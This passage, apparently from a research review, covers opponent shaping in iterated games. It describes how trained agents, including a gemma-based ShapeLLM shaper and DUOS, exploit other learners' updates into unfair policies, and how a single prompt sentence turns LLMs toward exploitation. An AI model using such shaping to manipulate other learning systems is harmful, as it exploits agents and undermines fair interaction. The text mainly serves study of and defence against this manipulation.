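The ShapeLLM method trains two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Each copy reads the payoffs in its prompt and answers with a single token, such as "C" or "D". A copy that gives any other answer is penalized, and the round is removed from both players' histories.

One copy is a naive learner. Its prompt contains the rules and the outcome of the previous round, so its policy is a memory-one strategy defined by five cooperation probabilities. After each 20-round episode, it updates its policy with PPO to increase its reward per episode.

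The other copy is the shaper. Its prompt also lists how often each outcome has occurred, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3", and this count carries over when the learner updates. The shaper updates only after five episodes, to raise its total reward over all of them. Language models of this type lack the internal state that Khan and colleagues' Shaper has, so the running count takes its place.

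After training, each pair played 100 games. The shaper results below are averages over five training runs:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper | What the learner could secure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1, by always defecting |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0, by choosing at random |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1, by always swerving |
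| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1, by always hunting hare |

### Why this is not extortion

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator scores 4 instead of the usual 5, and the other payoffs are still 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. The scores imply that the learner cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%.

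An extortioner must leave its opponent with more than the mutual-defection payoff. To do that with a fully cooperative learner, the shaper would have to cooperate in more than a third of rounds, which would keep its own score below 3.67. The shaper scored 3.96, and the learner got 0.90 a round less than it could have had by always defecting, so the shaper was exploiting the learner's update process rather than playing an extortion strategy.

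The shaper's behavior during training fits this account. It cooperated often at first, then cut its cooperation sharply. It held steady for a while, which kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced its cooperation almost to zero.

Two naive learners with the same settings as this one did learn to defect, so this learner was capable of it. It probably failed to do so because PPO learns only from moves the model tries, and a learner that cooperates more than 99% of the time rarely finds out what defecting would earn. Garcia Segura and colleagues met a similar problem when they listed the two actions in reverse order in the prompt. Both models then started out cooperating almost every time, and in some runs they never changed. After the researchers added a temporary reward for trying both moves, the shaper exploited the learner as before, scoring 3.99 to the learner's 0.02.

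Freezing the shaper while the learner continues to train would test this explanation. If the learner eventually tried defecting often enough, it should switch to defecting, and the shaper's score would fall toward 1. Games of 50 and 100 rounds gave the same scores as games of 20, but lengthening the games does not extend the learner's training.

In matching pennies, the shaper won 99.5% of rounds, which it could do only because the learner's choices had become predictable.

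In Chicken, the learner was right to swerve. A player who swerves alone gets 1 and the other gets 3, but each loses 5 if they crash, so swerving is the best reply to an opponent that always goes straight. Pairs of naive learners also settled into one player swerving and the other going straight, but which player swerved varied from run to run. The shaper made the learner the one that swerved. The shaper has the advantage of committing first, and more training would not help the learner escape it.

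### How robust is the result?

The letters that label the two actions affect how often a language model cooperates before any training. Garcia Segura and colleagues searched all 325 pairs of capital letters for labels that made the learner start out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. They trained separate shapers against each learner. The shapers scored between 3.95 and 3.99, and the learners between 0.01 and 0.07. Shapers reduced their own cooperation faster against learners that started out more cooperative. Those learners also ended with slightly lower scores, although the differences are within the margin of error.

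Before training, all three learners cooperated 75% to 89% of the time after the other player had exploited them, at least as often as they did after mutual cooperation. They were easy targets in this respect, and a model that started out retaliating might be harder to shape.

Presenting the payoffs as a table weakened the effect. The shaper scored 3.50 and the learner 0.53. The shaper's score alone would be compatible with extortion here, but the learner still scored well below the mutual-defection payoff.

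The shaper's extra information could explain its success. To check, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still ended at 1.00, and in matching pennies they stayed near 0. In Chicken, the better-informed player won 2.60 to 1.38, but the information did not seem to explain the win. When the researchers changed the other player's action labels, and with them its initial habits, the better-informed player lost every run, 1.00 to 3.00.

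This rules out the counts within an episode as a sufficient cause, but leaves several other possible causes. The shaper also remembers earlier episodes, aims for reward over a longer period and updates less often. In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, its learning rate was a tenth of the learner's. Slow adaptation may have helped the shaper, as it helped the hosts in Hilbe and colleagues' simulation.

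ShapeLLM tests each shaper on the learner it trained with. Its players start from the base model only once, at the beginning of training, whereas M-FOS played against a new learner in every trial. ShapeLLM's scores therefore show that a shaper can lead one particular learner into a bad policy, but not how it would do against a learner it had never played.

### When the shaper helps

In the stag hunt, two players who hunt stag get 4 each. A player who hunts stag alone gets 0 while the other gets 3 for hunting hare, and two hare hunters get 1 each. Pairs of naive learners settled on hare in 90% of runs. With a shaper, every run ended with both players hunting stag.

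The shaper could not gain by exploiting the other player in the stag hunt, because its highest payoff requires both players to hunt stag. Garcia Segura and colleagues got a similar result in the prisoner's dilemma by raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then averaged 5.88 and the learner 2.86. As with M-FOS, whether the learner gains or loses depends on the reward the developer gives the shaper.

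Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding their shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs, but this changes the game's equilibrium. The shaper then does better by cooperating whatever the learner does. The learner's best reply is to defect, so an agent that aims to benefit both players can itself be exploited.

### How language models respond to a fixed extortioner

A model whose parameters stay fixed during play has no updates to exploit, but it can still change its moves in response to the history of the game. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SODE* with the two extortionate and two generous programs that Hilbe and colleagues had used with German students. Five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program. The prompt included the number of rounds and an instruction to maximize the model's total score.

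The table gives differences in percentage points. For the students, the first of these differences was 33.5 points.

| Model | Cooperation with generous programs minus cooperation with extortioners | Cooperation after mutual cooperation minus cooperation after being exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +53 | +93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +33 | +47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +2 | +9 |
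| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | +7 | +14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | −12 | −28 |

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mostly ended up near mutual defection in games against extortioners, so neither player profited. Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as passively compliant and therefore easy to exploit.

The best reply to fixed extortioners like these, and to the generous programs, is to cooperate every time. Llama cooperated less with the generous programs than with the extortioners, so it does not seem to have learned this.

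Qwen's refusal does not look like an attempt to get better terms either. In its written reasoning, it compared average payoffs against an opponent that cooperates with some probability $p$. Cooperating would earn $3p$ and defecting $4p+1$, which is higher, so it defected. Defecting is correct for a single round, but the calculation ignores how the current move affects the opponent's next one.

Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt reminding the models that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. Qwen began to cooperate steadily with the generous programs but still refused the extortioners, and the gap between them rose from 53 to 80 points. Llama's gap barely changed, from −12 to −10.

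### Strategies inferred for larger models

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked five models from 2024 and 2025 what they would do in the opening round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times. The answers give a memory-one strategy for each model. The last two columns show how that strategy would do against the running example of an extortioner with a factor of 3. These results are calculated, not taken from games that the models played.

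| Model | Cooperates after both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting | After both defected | Extortioner's payoff | Model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2.91 | 1.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | 2.83 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | 2.76 | 1.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | 1.90 | 1.30 |
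| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In every case, the extortioner gets less than the 3 points a round it would get by cooperating fairly. This follows from another result by Pal and colleagues, that all five strategies are partners when the game has no end. By resisting, the models earn between 0.27 and 0.91 points a round less than they would by always cooperating.

The models differ more in how they would treat a player who always cooperates. After defecting once by accident against such a player, Claude would return to cooperation at once, and Llama almost always would. GPT-4o would keep defecting indefinitely, and Gemini would do so for 50 rounds on average. These two models resist the extortioner most strongly, but they would also take the most from a player who always cooperates.

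Adding a single sentence to the prompt can override all this. When Pal and colleagues told the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five switched to defecting in every round, except that GPT-5 and Llama sometimes did not defect in the first. Telling the models to maximize their own points had nearly the same effect on Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. The SODE prompt contained a similar instruction, so its wording may account for some of the defection Jung and colleagues measured.

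Tournaments against classical strategies provide some evidence about how language models handle hostile opponents, though not extortioners. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did very badly in hostile populations, while Google's Gemini models exploited cooperators and retaliated against defectors. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models detected a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds, which could protect them from an opponent that builds trust and then defects. ShapeLLM's learner could not detect changes this way because it saw only one past round and otherwise depended on its updates.

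### Conversation and deployment

ShapeLLM's players could not talk. Conversation might help either side, since a learner could ask for fair terms and a manipulator could make promises. But talking does not by itself make naive learners cooperative. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports that ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in every game tested. In one negotiation game, the agents honestly told each other what they held, then each proposed to take all the coins.

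Training can also make language models better at inferring other players' roles and predicting their decisions. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports this result for games such as Avalon, in which some players hide their roles during a public discussion. A shaper could use the same skills, but the opponents in these games were ordinary pretrained models, so the results do not show whether conversation can steer what another model learns.

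A deployed model would be exposed in the way ShapeLLM's learner was only if it kept training on its interactions and was rewarded for doing well in them. The manipulator would also have to supply a large share of the training data, and in the experiment it supplied all of it. A model that trains continually with a few regular partners comes close to this situation. A model updated occasionally on many users' data would probably be much harder to steer, unless the manipulator controlled many of those users.

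The manipulator also has to keep interacting with the model as it changes. ShapeLLM's learner updated after every episode, so the shaper could soon see the effects of its behavior. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that continually learning models could be vulnerable even to opponents with no knowledge of or control over them. Their shaper worked without access to the learner's parameters, but like M-FOS, it needed long training, 200 to 300 epochs alongside that learner. The researchers also adjusted its learning settings for each game and opponent.

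Keeping a model's parameters fixed prevents other agents from exploiting its parameter updates, but the model can still adapt within one long game by using the history in its prompt. Other agents can learn to extort a co-player that adapts this way.

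## Why can training in a mixed population turn extortion into cooperation?

Two extortioners with fixed strategies hold each other to the mutual-defection payoff, but two that keep learning can end up cooperating, because each makes cooperation the other's best reply. Meulemans and colleagues used this effect to train cooperative agents in 2024, and Weis and colleagues reproduced it in 2026 with a simpler method. In both studies, agents that trained only with each other from the start ended up defecting. They learned to cooperate when the training population also contained naive learners or players with random fixed strategies.

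### What changes when extortioners keep learning

Both groups use payoffs in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each player therefore gets 1 point from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. In this game, a player is an extortioner with a factor of 3 if it cooperates with probability 5/7 after its co-player cooperates and never after its co-player defects. When two of these players meet, they eventually stop cooperating, and both average 0 points.

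Now suppose each extortioner improves its own payoff in small steps, as a naive learner does. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) derives the gradient for players that react only to the co-player's last move. Let $p$ be a player's probability of cooperating after its co-player cooperates, and $q$ its probability after its co-player defects. As in the LOLA example with the same payoffs, cooperating more often raises a player's payoff whenever the co-player's $p-q$ is above 1/2. For these extortioners $p-q$ is 5/7, so each gains by cooperating more often with the other.

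At first only $q$ rises, because both players are defecting and there is no cooperation to return. Once $q$ is above 0, each sometimes cooperates after a defection, the other often returns it, and $p$ starts to rise too. If the players stay identical, the gradient moves them along a quarter circle:

$$(1-p)^2+q^2=\left(\tfrac{2}{7}\right)^2$$

They stop at $p=1$ and $q=2/7$. Both now return cooperation every time and forgive two defections in seven, and each gets 1 a round. The outcome is quite different if only one of them learns:

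| Which extortioner keeps learning? | A's payoff per round | B's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

This doesn't contradict the theorem about two extortioners, because each enforces its three-to-one split only while its strategy stays fixed, and in the bottom row both have changed strategies.

The outcome depends on where the two players start. If they begin with an extortion factor above about 4.6, $p-q$ falls to 1/2 and learning stops before $p$ reaches 1. With a factor of 10, they stay at about 0.16 points a round. If they instead start by cooperating half the time regardless of what happened before, $p-q=0$, and the same learning rule leads them to mutual defection.

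### Where the reciprocity comes from

Agents that start with random or uncooperative policies therefore need a reason to start reciprocating before they can lead each other to cooperate. According to Meulemans and colleagues, naive learners provide that reason, because a learning-aware agent gains by extorting them and must return some of their cooperation to extort them.

Meulemans and colleagues first studied this using exact gradients and policies consisting of five cooperation probabilities. Even a learning-aware agent that began by always defecting learned to extort naive learners. Agents that had already learned to extort became cooperative when they were then trained against each other. This matches the bottom row of the table. In this simple setting, a learning-aware agent facing another learning-aware agent follows the ordinary gradient of its own payoff.

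It also explains why M-FOS agents learned to cooperate when Lu and colleagues started them against naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. Meulemans and colleagues found that the gradual replacement isn't necessary. Their learning-aware agents played both naive learners and each other throughout training, and still learned to cooperate with each other. Playing naive learners pushes agents from defection toward extortion, and playing each other pushes them on toward cooperation.

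In a control experiment without naive learners, the learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. Although they were capable of learning-aware behavior, they never saw a co-player learn during a trial, so their gradients carried no information about how reciprocity could change a co-player's behavior.

Naive learners can move learning-aware agents away from pure defection. If two learning-aware agents always defect and train only with each other, neither gains from any small change. Once naive learners join them, a learning-aware agent gains by raising one of its five cooperation probabilities, the chance of cooperating after it defected and its co-player cooperated. This slightly rewards naive learners for cooperating and encourages them to do so again. In a run that started with every cooperation probability near 1%, the learning-aware agents quickly learned to influence naive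 learners. Later, the learning-aware agents became more likely to cooperate in the first round, and then they abruptly began cooperating with each other.

Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the mixed population either. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved away from it because a different policy made naive learners cooperate sooner. These agents still cooperated fully with each other. This is worrying for anyone who wants fair agents, because even an agent that begins with a fair strategy has an incentive to change how it treats weaker learners.

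Variation in learning rates can lead to cooperation even without learning-aware agents. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that all played each other and followed the gradient of their own payoffs. The population ended up always defecting when every agent had the same learning rate, but close to generous tit-for-tat when the rates varied around the same average. In the second case, agents cooperated whenever their opponent had just cooperated, and about half the time when it had just defected.

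Forgiveness collapsed early in both cases, but the slow learners were still returning cooperation at a high rate when it did. With enough slow learners in the population, the others gained by cooperating. Cooperation in the varied population could also recover from a disturbance, which Wolfe and Plotkin prove is impossible when everyone learns at the same rate. The final strategy offers little protection, though, because a player that always defects against it earns almost as much as one that cooperates.

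### Crediting an action for what the co-player learns

Exact gradients are available only in simple games, so Meulemans and colleagues also developed COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), which works from sampled play. Deciding which later rewards to credit to an action is difficult because a naive learner usually plays many games in parallel and bases each update on the average of the whole batch.

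In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, a batch had 16 parallel games. Each game ran for 20 episodes of 10 rounds, and the naive learner updated after every episode. A move by the learning-aware agent affects only its own game until the next update. That game contributes about a sixteenth of the update, but the update changes the learner's behavior in all 16 games.

Suppose the agent gains 1 point in the current episode by defecting in one game, but defecting in all 16 games would make the learner so much less cooperative that the agent would later lose 8 points in each game. A single defection has about a sixteenth of that effect, so the agent later loses about half a point in each of the 16 games. The total loss is about 8 points, which is more than the 1 point it gained, so it should not defect.

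COALA-PG reaches this conclusion because it averages both current and future rewards over the batch. Meulemans and colleagues compared it with the M-FOS rule and with a simpler rule that treats each game as if it were separate:

| Rule | Reward counted from the current episode | Reward counted from later episodes | Net credit for the defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | This game's, divided by 16 | Average of all 16 games | 0.06 − 0.5 = −0.44 |
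| M-FOS | This game's, in full | Average of all 16 games | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| Separate games | This game's, in full | This game's only | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 |

The last two rules give too much weight to the current episode, and the error grows with batch size. COALA-PG also sums the contributions from the parallel games. Averaging them again would shrink the learning signal in larger batches, where each move has less influence on the learner.

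When the co-player is another learning-aware agent, there is no such update to influence, and COALA-PG uses an ordinary policy gradient. Whoever runs the training therefore has to know which co-players are naive. The agent is not told and has to infer from the history what kind of player it faces.

Meulemans and colleagues tested the rules on learning-aware agents, which were recurrent networks that remembered all 20 episodes. Naive learners remembered only the current episode. Each learning-aware agent met a naive learner three-quarters of the time and another learning-aware agent the rest. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. Learning-aware agents defected against each other when trained with either of the other two rules, or with COALA-PG but no naive learners.

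M-FOS's failure here doesn't conflict with its earlier success. Lu and colleagues used exact expected payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, so the learner's update did not depend on a batch of sampled games. For their comparison, Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed the M-FOS rule from its published code and gave it the same recurrent network as COALA-PG. They did not test the original two-network design in this setting.

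M-FOS agents also cooperated when their learning-aware partner was a COALA-PG agent. The COALA-PG agent averaged 0.850 a round and the M-FOS agent 0.853, close to the payoff of 1 for full cooperation. One agent with a better learning rule was therefore enough to move the other from defection to cooperation, and it did not earn more than its partner.

### Why LOLA must not look too far ahead

LOLA agents learn to cooperate without naive learners in the population, which seems to contradict this account. Meulemans and colleagues explain that when a LOLA agent looks ahead, it simulates a naive learner that starts from the co-player's current policy.

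If a LOLA agent simulates only one or two of its co-player's learning updates, the simulated co-player still behaves much like the real one. The agent therefore learns both how to influence a naive learner and how to respond to another LOLA agent, as it would in a mixed population. After many simulated updates, the co-player in the simulation has already given in to extortion and no longer resembles the real one, so the agent is left with only the incentive to extort.

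In experiments with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead but scored poorly when they looked many updates ahead. Low scores could mean either that both agents were trying to extort each other or that both always defected. To find out which, Meulemans and colleagues froze an agent trained to look 20 updates ahead and had a new naive learner train against it. The learner came to cooperate on unfair terms, which it would not have done against an agent that always defected, so the two LOLA agents had been trying to extort each other.

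Adding back some of the ordinary gradient, which treats the co-player's current policy as fixed, improved the agents' scores. Agents that looked one or two updates ahead needed none of it, but for agents that looked 20 updates ahead, it made up 60% of the mixture. Foresight is therefore not enough for cooperation, and looking further ahead can make outcomes worse if an agent wrongly assumes that its co-player is a naive learner.

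### Sharing a river and an orchard

Meulemans and colleagues also trained agents in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game in which cooperation takes a series of actions, as in the Coin Game. The players move around a small grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. Picking an apple earns 1 point. Patches of dirt keep appearing in the river, and apples stop growing when there are three or more.

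The game starts with three patches, so no apples grow until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns nothing directly, and each player does better if the other does it. A player can also zap a nearby opponent, which usually freezes the opponent for five steps. Zapping can punish the opponent or keep it away from the apples.

When COALA-PG agents trained only against naive learners, they earned more than agents trained with the other methods. They took advantage of the naive learners, who did more of the cleaning and zapped less often. But the naive learners also earned more than they did with the other agents, because the river was cleaner and more apples grew. Without a measure of what each player could secure on its own, these results can't show whether the COALA-PG agents were extorting the naive learners in the strict sense.

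Agents trained in a mixed population shared the cleaning more evenly, zapped each other less and earned more than agents trained with the other methods. The naive learners in this population started as copies of the learning-aware agents, so they already knew how to play and were naive only in how they learned. Beginners would have taken too long to learn the game.

### Adapting within a single game

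COALA-PG still requires someone to divide the population into naive learners that update often and learning-aware agents that update slowly. Weis and colleagues removed this division. Their learning agents play half their games against each other and half against random memory-one players, whose five cooperation probabilities never change during a game. Each game lasts 100 rounds, and the agents aren't told whom they face.

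To do well, an agent has to infer its co-player's strategy from the moves so far and adjust to it before the game ends. Researchers call this in-context learning because the agent adapts to the history it has seen while its parameters stay the same. Such an agent resembles a naive learner within a game, but its parameters change between games, so it can also learn to influence how another agent adapts.

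Most of the random players do little to teach an agent to cooperate because, with the payoffs used here, always defecting against about 93% of them earns more in the long run than always cooperating. They are useful because they vary, so an agent that defected against everyone would miss the gains available from the few that reciprocate.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. One was advantage actor-critic, or A2C, a standard policy-gradient method that compares each action's result with the result the agent expected. The other was their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement, or PPI, which works as follows:

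1. A recurrent network learns to predict the agent's own moves, its co-player's moves and the rewards. It starts with 200,000 games between random memory-one players.
2. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after cooperating and after defecting.
3. It makes the move with the higher predicted reward slightly more likely than the network would have predicted. For example, an advantage of 10 points raises the odds of that move by about 10%.
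4. The agent plays 20,000 games this way. A new network then learns from these and all earlier games, and the process repeats for 30 phases.

These small changes accumulate because each new network learns to predict the improved behavior and then improves on it again. The simulations also include the co-player's likely responses, so the agent can take into account that defecting now may make the co-player less cooperative later.

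In experiments with 10 random seeds, agents in the mixed population learned to cooperate with each other under both algorithms. Partway through training, they still tried to extort each other at the start of a game but cooperated more as it went on. Against random players that did not reciprocate, they mostly defected.

### Taking the process apart

To see how this happened, Weis and colleagues trained agents one stage at a time. They first trained a PPI agent only against random players, and it learned to find the best reply to its opponent's strategy during a game. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt.

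Finally, they trained two of the new extortioners against each other. Each made the other more cooperative during a game, and their parameter updates reinforced the change from one game to the next. The agents in the full mixed population go through all these stages at once.

The results with A2C were less tidy. The agent trained to exploit a frozen A2C agent averaged about 1.25 a round, compared with about 0.9 for its PPI counterpart. With these payoffs, an agent that averages 1.25 leaves its co-player with at most 0.5. The PPI extortioner's 0.9 is less than the 1 that each agent could have earned by fully cooperating. Weis and colleagues suggest that either the frozen PPI agent was harder to exploit or A2C found a better way to exploit its target. The A2C agent's irregular behavior looked more like a complicated attack on one particular opponent than like ordinary extortion.

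When two A2C extortioners trained against each other, they first moved toward cooperation, but some pairs later collapsed into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute the collapse to unstable training.

Two controls support the claim that agents need to adapt to unknown co-players. In one, agents received either a random player's exact probabilities or a marker for another learner, so they no longer had to infer whom they were facing. The learning agents ended up defecting against each other. This could matter in practice because deployed agents may often know which system they are dealing with.

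The other control removed the random players, and mutual defection returned. For PPI, Weis and colleagues also replaced the initial games between random players with meaningless sequences of moves, so the PPI comparison changed two things. A2C agents have no such initial data and also defected, so the absence of random players is the more likely cause.

The fixed length of the games raises another doubt, because cooperation can break down when players know which round is last. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds because their small networks play a game of that length much as they would an endless one, but a more capable agent might learn to defect near the end.

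The paper's theoretical analysis doesn't settle whether cooperation will last either. If PPI agents stop changing and predict actual play perfectly, they are in what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent does what it expects to bring the most reward, but it may be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. Two agents can therefore cooperate because each overestimates how harshly the other would punish defection, or defect because neither believes that the other would return cooperation.

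### How well does this protect an agent?

Mixed training works well between equally capable agents. COALA-PG agents avoid both mutual defection and mutual extortion, and they can bring M-FOS agents to cooperate. But protection against extortion depends on the other agent continuing to learn. In the example of two extortioners, the one that stops learning gets 1.29 a round instead of 1, while the other gets 0.43. Each would therefore prefer to commit to extortion and let the other adapt.

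An attacker can get this advantage by training against a copy of the agent and then keeping its own policy fixed. Weis and colleagues showed this danger with their frozen PPI agent, which could still adapt within a game and so learned to accept unfair terms. That agent had trained only against random players, though. An agent from the full mixed population has also trained against learners that tried to extort it, so it may be harder to exploit. One could test this by freezing such an agent and training a new exploiter against it.

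How fast each agent learns also matters. Meulemans and colleagues expect that a COALA-PG agent would extort LOLA agents as it does naive learners, although they did not run the experiment. The COALA-PG agent would observe a LOLA agent's entire learning process many times, while the LOLA agent would never observe how COALA-PG learns. By the same reasoning, an attacker that observed many COALA-PG agents training might be able to exploit them.

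Mixed training is better at getting agents to cooperate with each other than at stopping them from exploiting other players. After training, COALA-PG agents cooperate with each other but still extort naive learners. The method can't leave those learners out of training, because the agents then return to mutual defection. The random players that Weis and colleagues use don't solve this problem either, because an agent that has learned the best reply to every fixed strategy will defect against a player that always cooperates.

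Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, found an even sharper contrast between how an agent treats its equals and how it treats weaker learners. They trained a network to decide how the agent, DUOS, should update its policy after each match, rather than training the policy directly. In the initial training, DUOS played copies of itself 40% of the time, naive learners 40%, and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected the other 20%. Later rounds added opponents trained to exploit it.

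By the end of a series of 50 matches, two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of rounds. Against a naive learner, DUOS cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds, while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the learner earned between 0.56 and 0.63 a round, less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting, so DUOS was exploiting the learner's updates rather than extorting it in the strict sense.

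Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. This confirmed that the learner had been cooperating because DUOS kept changing its policy. Once the policy stayed the same, the learner could defend itself.

The cooperation between copies of DUOS is weaker evidence for the mixed-population account than it may seem. When two copies played each other in training, each received the average of both payoffs as its reward. This directly encourages mutual cooperation, so the result doesn't show that purely selfish agents would have learned to cooperate.

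Their tournament also shows that agents trained only against naive learners can do poorly. Lee and colleagues reconstructed COALA-PG with this kind of training, and it finished last of nine methods in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, M-FOS, Shaper and DUOS all went straight, so they mostly crashed. DUOS had trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, so it had no experience of a game in which both players lose so much when neither yields.

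Weis and colleagues suggest that mixed training could extend to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used as a base for other systems. Such models already adapt to what they read and have seen many kinds of behavior. But diverse co-players alone don't make existing language models cooperate reliably. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of sustaining cooperation among language-model agents and found that repeating a game worked much less well when co-players varied. Contracts and mediators were the most effective. Those models had not gone through mixed-population training, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would help them.

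## Which learning rules limit what a manipulator can gain?

Some learning rules mathematically guarantee that the learner's average payoff will eventually come close to a benchmark, whatever the other player does. Researchers call the shortfall from that benchmark regret. Training in a mixed population offers no such guarantee, because a new attacker may behave unlike anything the agent has met.

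### External regret and swap regret

A player's external regret is how many more points it would have earned by playing the best fixed action in every round, if the other player's moves had stayed the same. In the earlier example, the manipulator cooperates for 100 rounds and then defects for 300, while the learner cooperates throughout and gets 300 points. Always defecting against the same moves would have earned the learner 5 × 100 + 1 × 300 = 800 points, so its external regret is 500, or 1.25 a round.

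A no-regret learner's external regret per round approaches zero over a long game, whoever it plays. Multiplicative weights, a popular no-regret rule, keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its total. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that with $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and $h$, the average regret after $n$ rounds is at most $2h\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. In the prisoner's dilemma, this bound is 0.42 per round after 400 rounds and 0.08 after 10,000. The learner has to randomize because an opponent who could predict every choice could make each one wrong.

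Swap regret has a stricter benchmark, which allows a different replacement for each action. For example, a player might have done better by choosing Mid every time it chose Right, and leaving its other choices alone. If $a_t$ is the learner's action in round $t$, $c_t$ the other player's, and $u$ the learner's payoff, the two quantities are

$$R_{\text{ext}}=\max_b\sum_t\left[u(b,c_t)-u(a_t,c_t)\right],\qquad R_{\text{swap}}=\max_\phi\sum_t\left[u(\phi(a_t),c_t)-u(a_t,c_t)\right]$$

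where $\phi$ is a rule that names a replacement for every action. External regret covers only the rules that replace everything with the same action $b$, so swap regret is never smaller.

The difference matters only when the learner has at least three actions. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, use a game like this one, with the manipulator's payoff first (the 0.1 stands in for a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer):

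| | Learner: Left | Learner: Mid | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulator: Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Manipulator: Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the manipulator plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, which is roughly what multiplicative weights does in a long game.

| Rounds | Manipulator | Learner | Manipulator earns | Learner earns |
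|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

The learner ends with 0 points. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 450, so the learner's external regret is zero. But Mid would have earned 1 point in each of the 450 rounds in which the learner played Right, so its swap regret is 450. The learner avoided Mid because Mid's total had fallen to −500 in the first half and took the whole second half to recover.

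### The Stackelberg value

The Stackelberg value is the most a leader can earn per round by committing to a possibly random policy when the follower plays its best reply. In this game it is 0. If the leader plays Bottom more than half the time, the follower's best reply is Mid and the leader gets −2. If the leader plays Bottom half the time or less, the leader gets 0 when the follower replies Left and at most 0 when the follower replies Right. The manipulator in the table earned 0.9 a round, more than any such commitment could earn.

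Deng and colleagues prove that a manipulator can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant in a technical sense. The manipulator adjusts its commitment slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the best one. In this game, it could play Top 51% of the time. Right would then earn the learner 0.02 more than Mid, and Left would earn it less than Mid. Each round in which the learner plays Mid or Left adds at least 0.02 to its expected regret, so the learner can play them in only a vanishing share of rounds. The manipulator averages −0.04, and a smaller adjustment brings its average closer to 0.

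Many common learners let a manipulator do better than that. Deng and colleagues' example works against every "mean-based" learner, one that rarely picks an action whose total is well behind the best. Multiplicative weights and several other standard algorithms are mean-based. A manipulator can work out such a learner's totals and steer them, as when it spent 500 rounds lowering Mid's total. The learner still averaged 0, which it could have secured by always playing Right. Low external regret protected the learner's payoff but did not tightly limit the manipulator's gain.

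Against a learner with no swap regret, the manipulator cannot beat the Stackelberg value by more than an amount that vanishes over time. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, the manipulator's moves in each group average out to a fixed mixture. The learner's action must be a best reply to that mixture, because otherwise switching to another action throughout the group would have raised the learner's payoff, and the learner would have swap regret. The manipulator can't earn more than the Stackelberg value when the learner plays a best reply to a fixed mixture. In the example, the manipulator plays Bottom whenever the learner plays Right, so a learner with no swap regret would switch from Right to Mid, and the manipulator would lose 2 a round.

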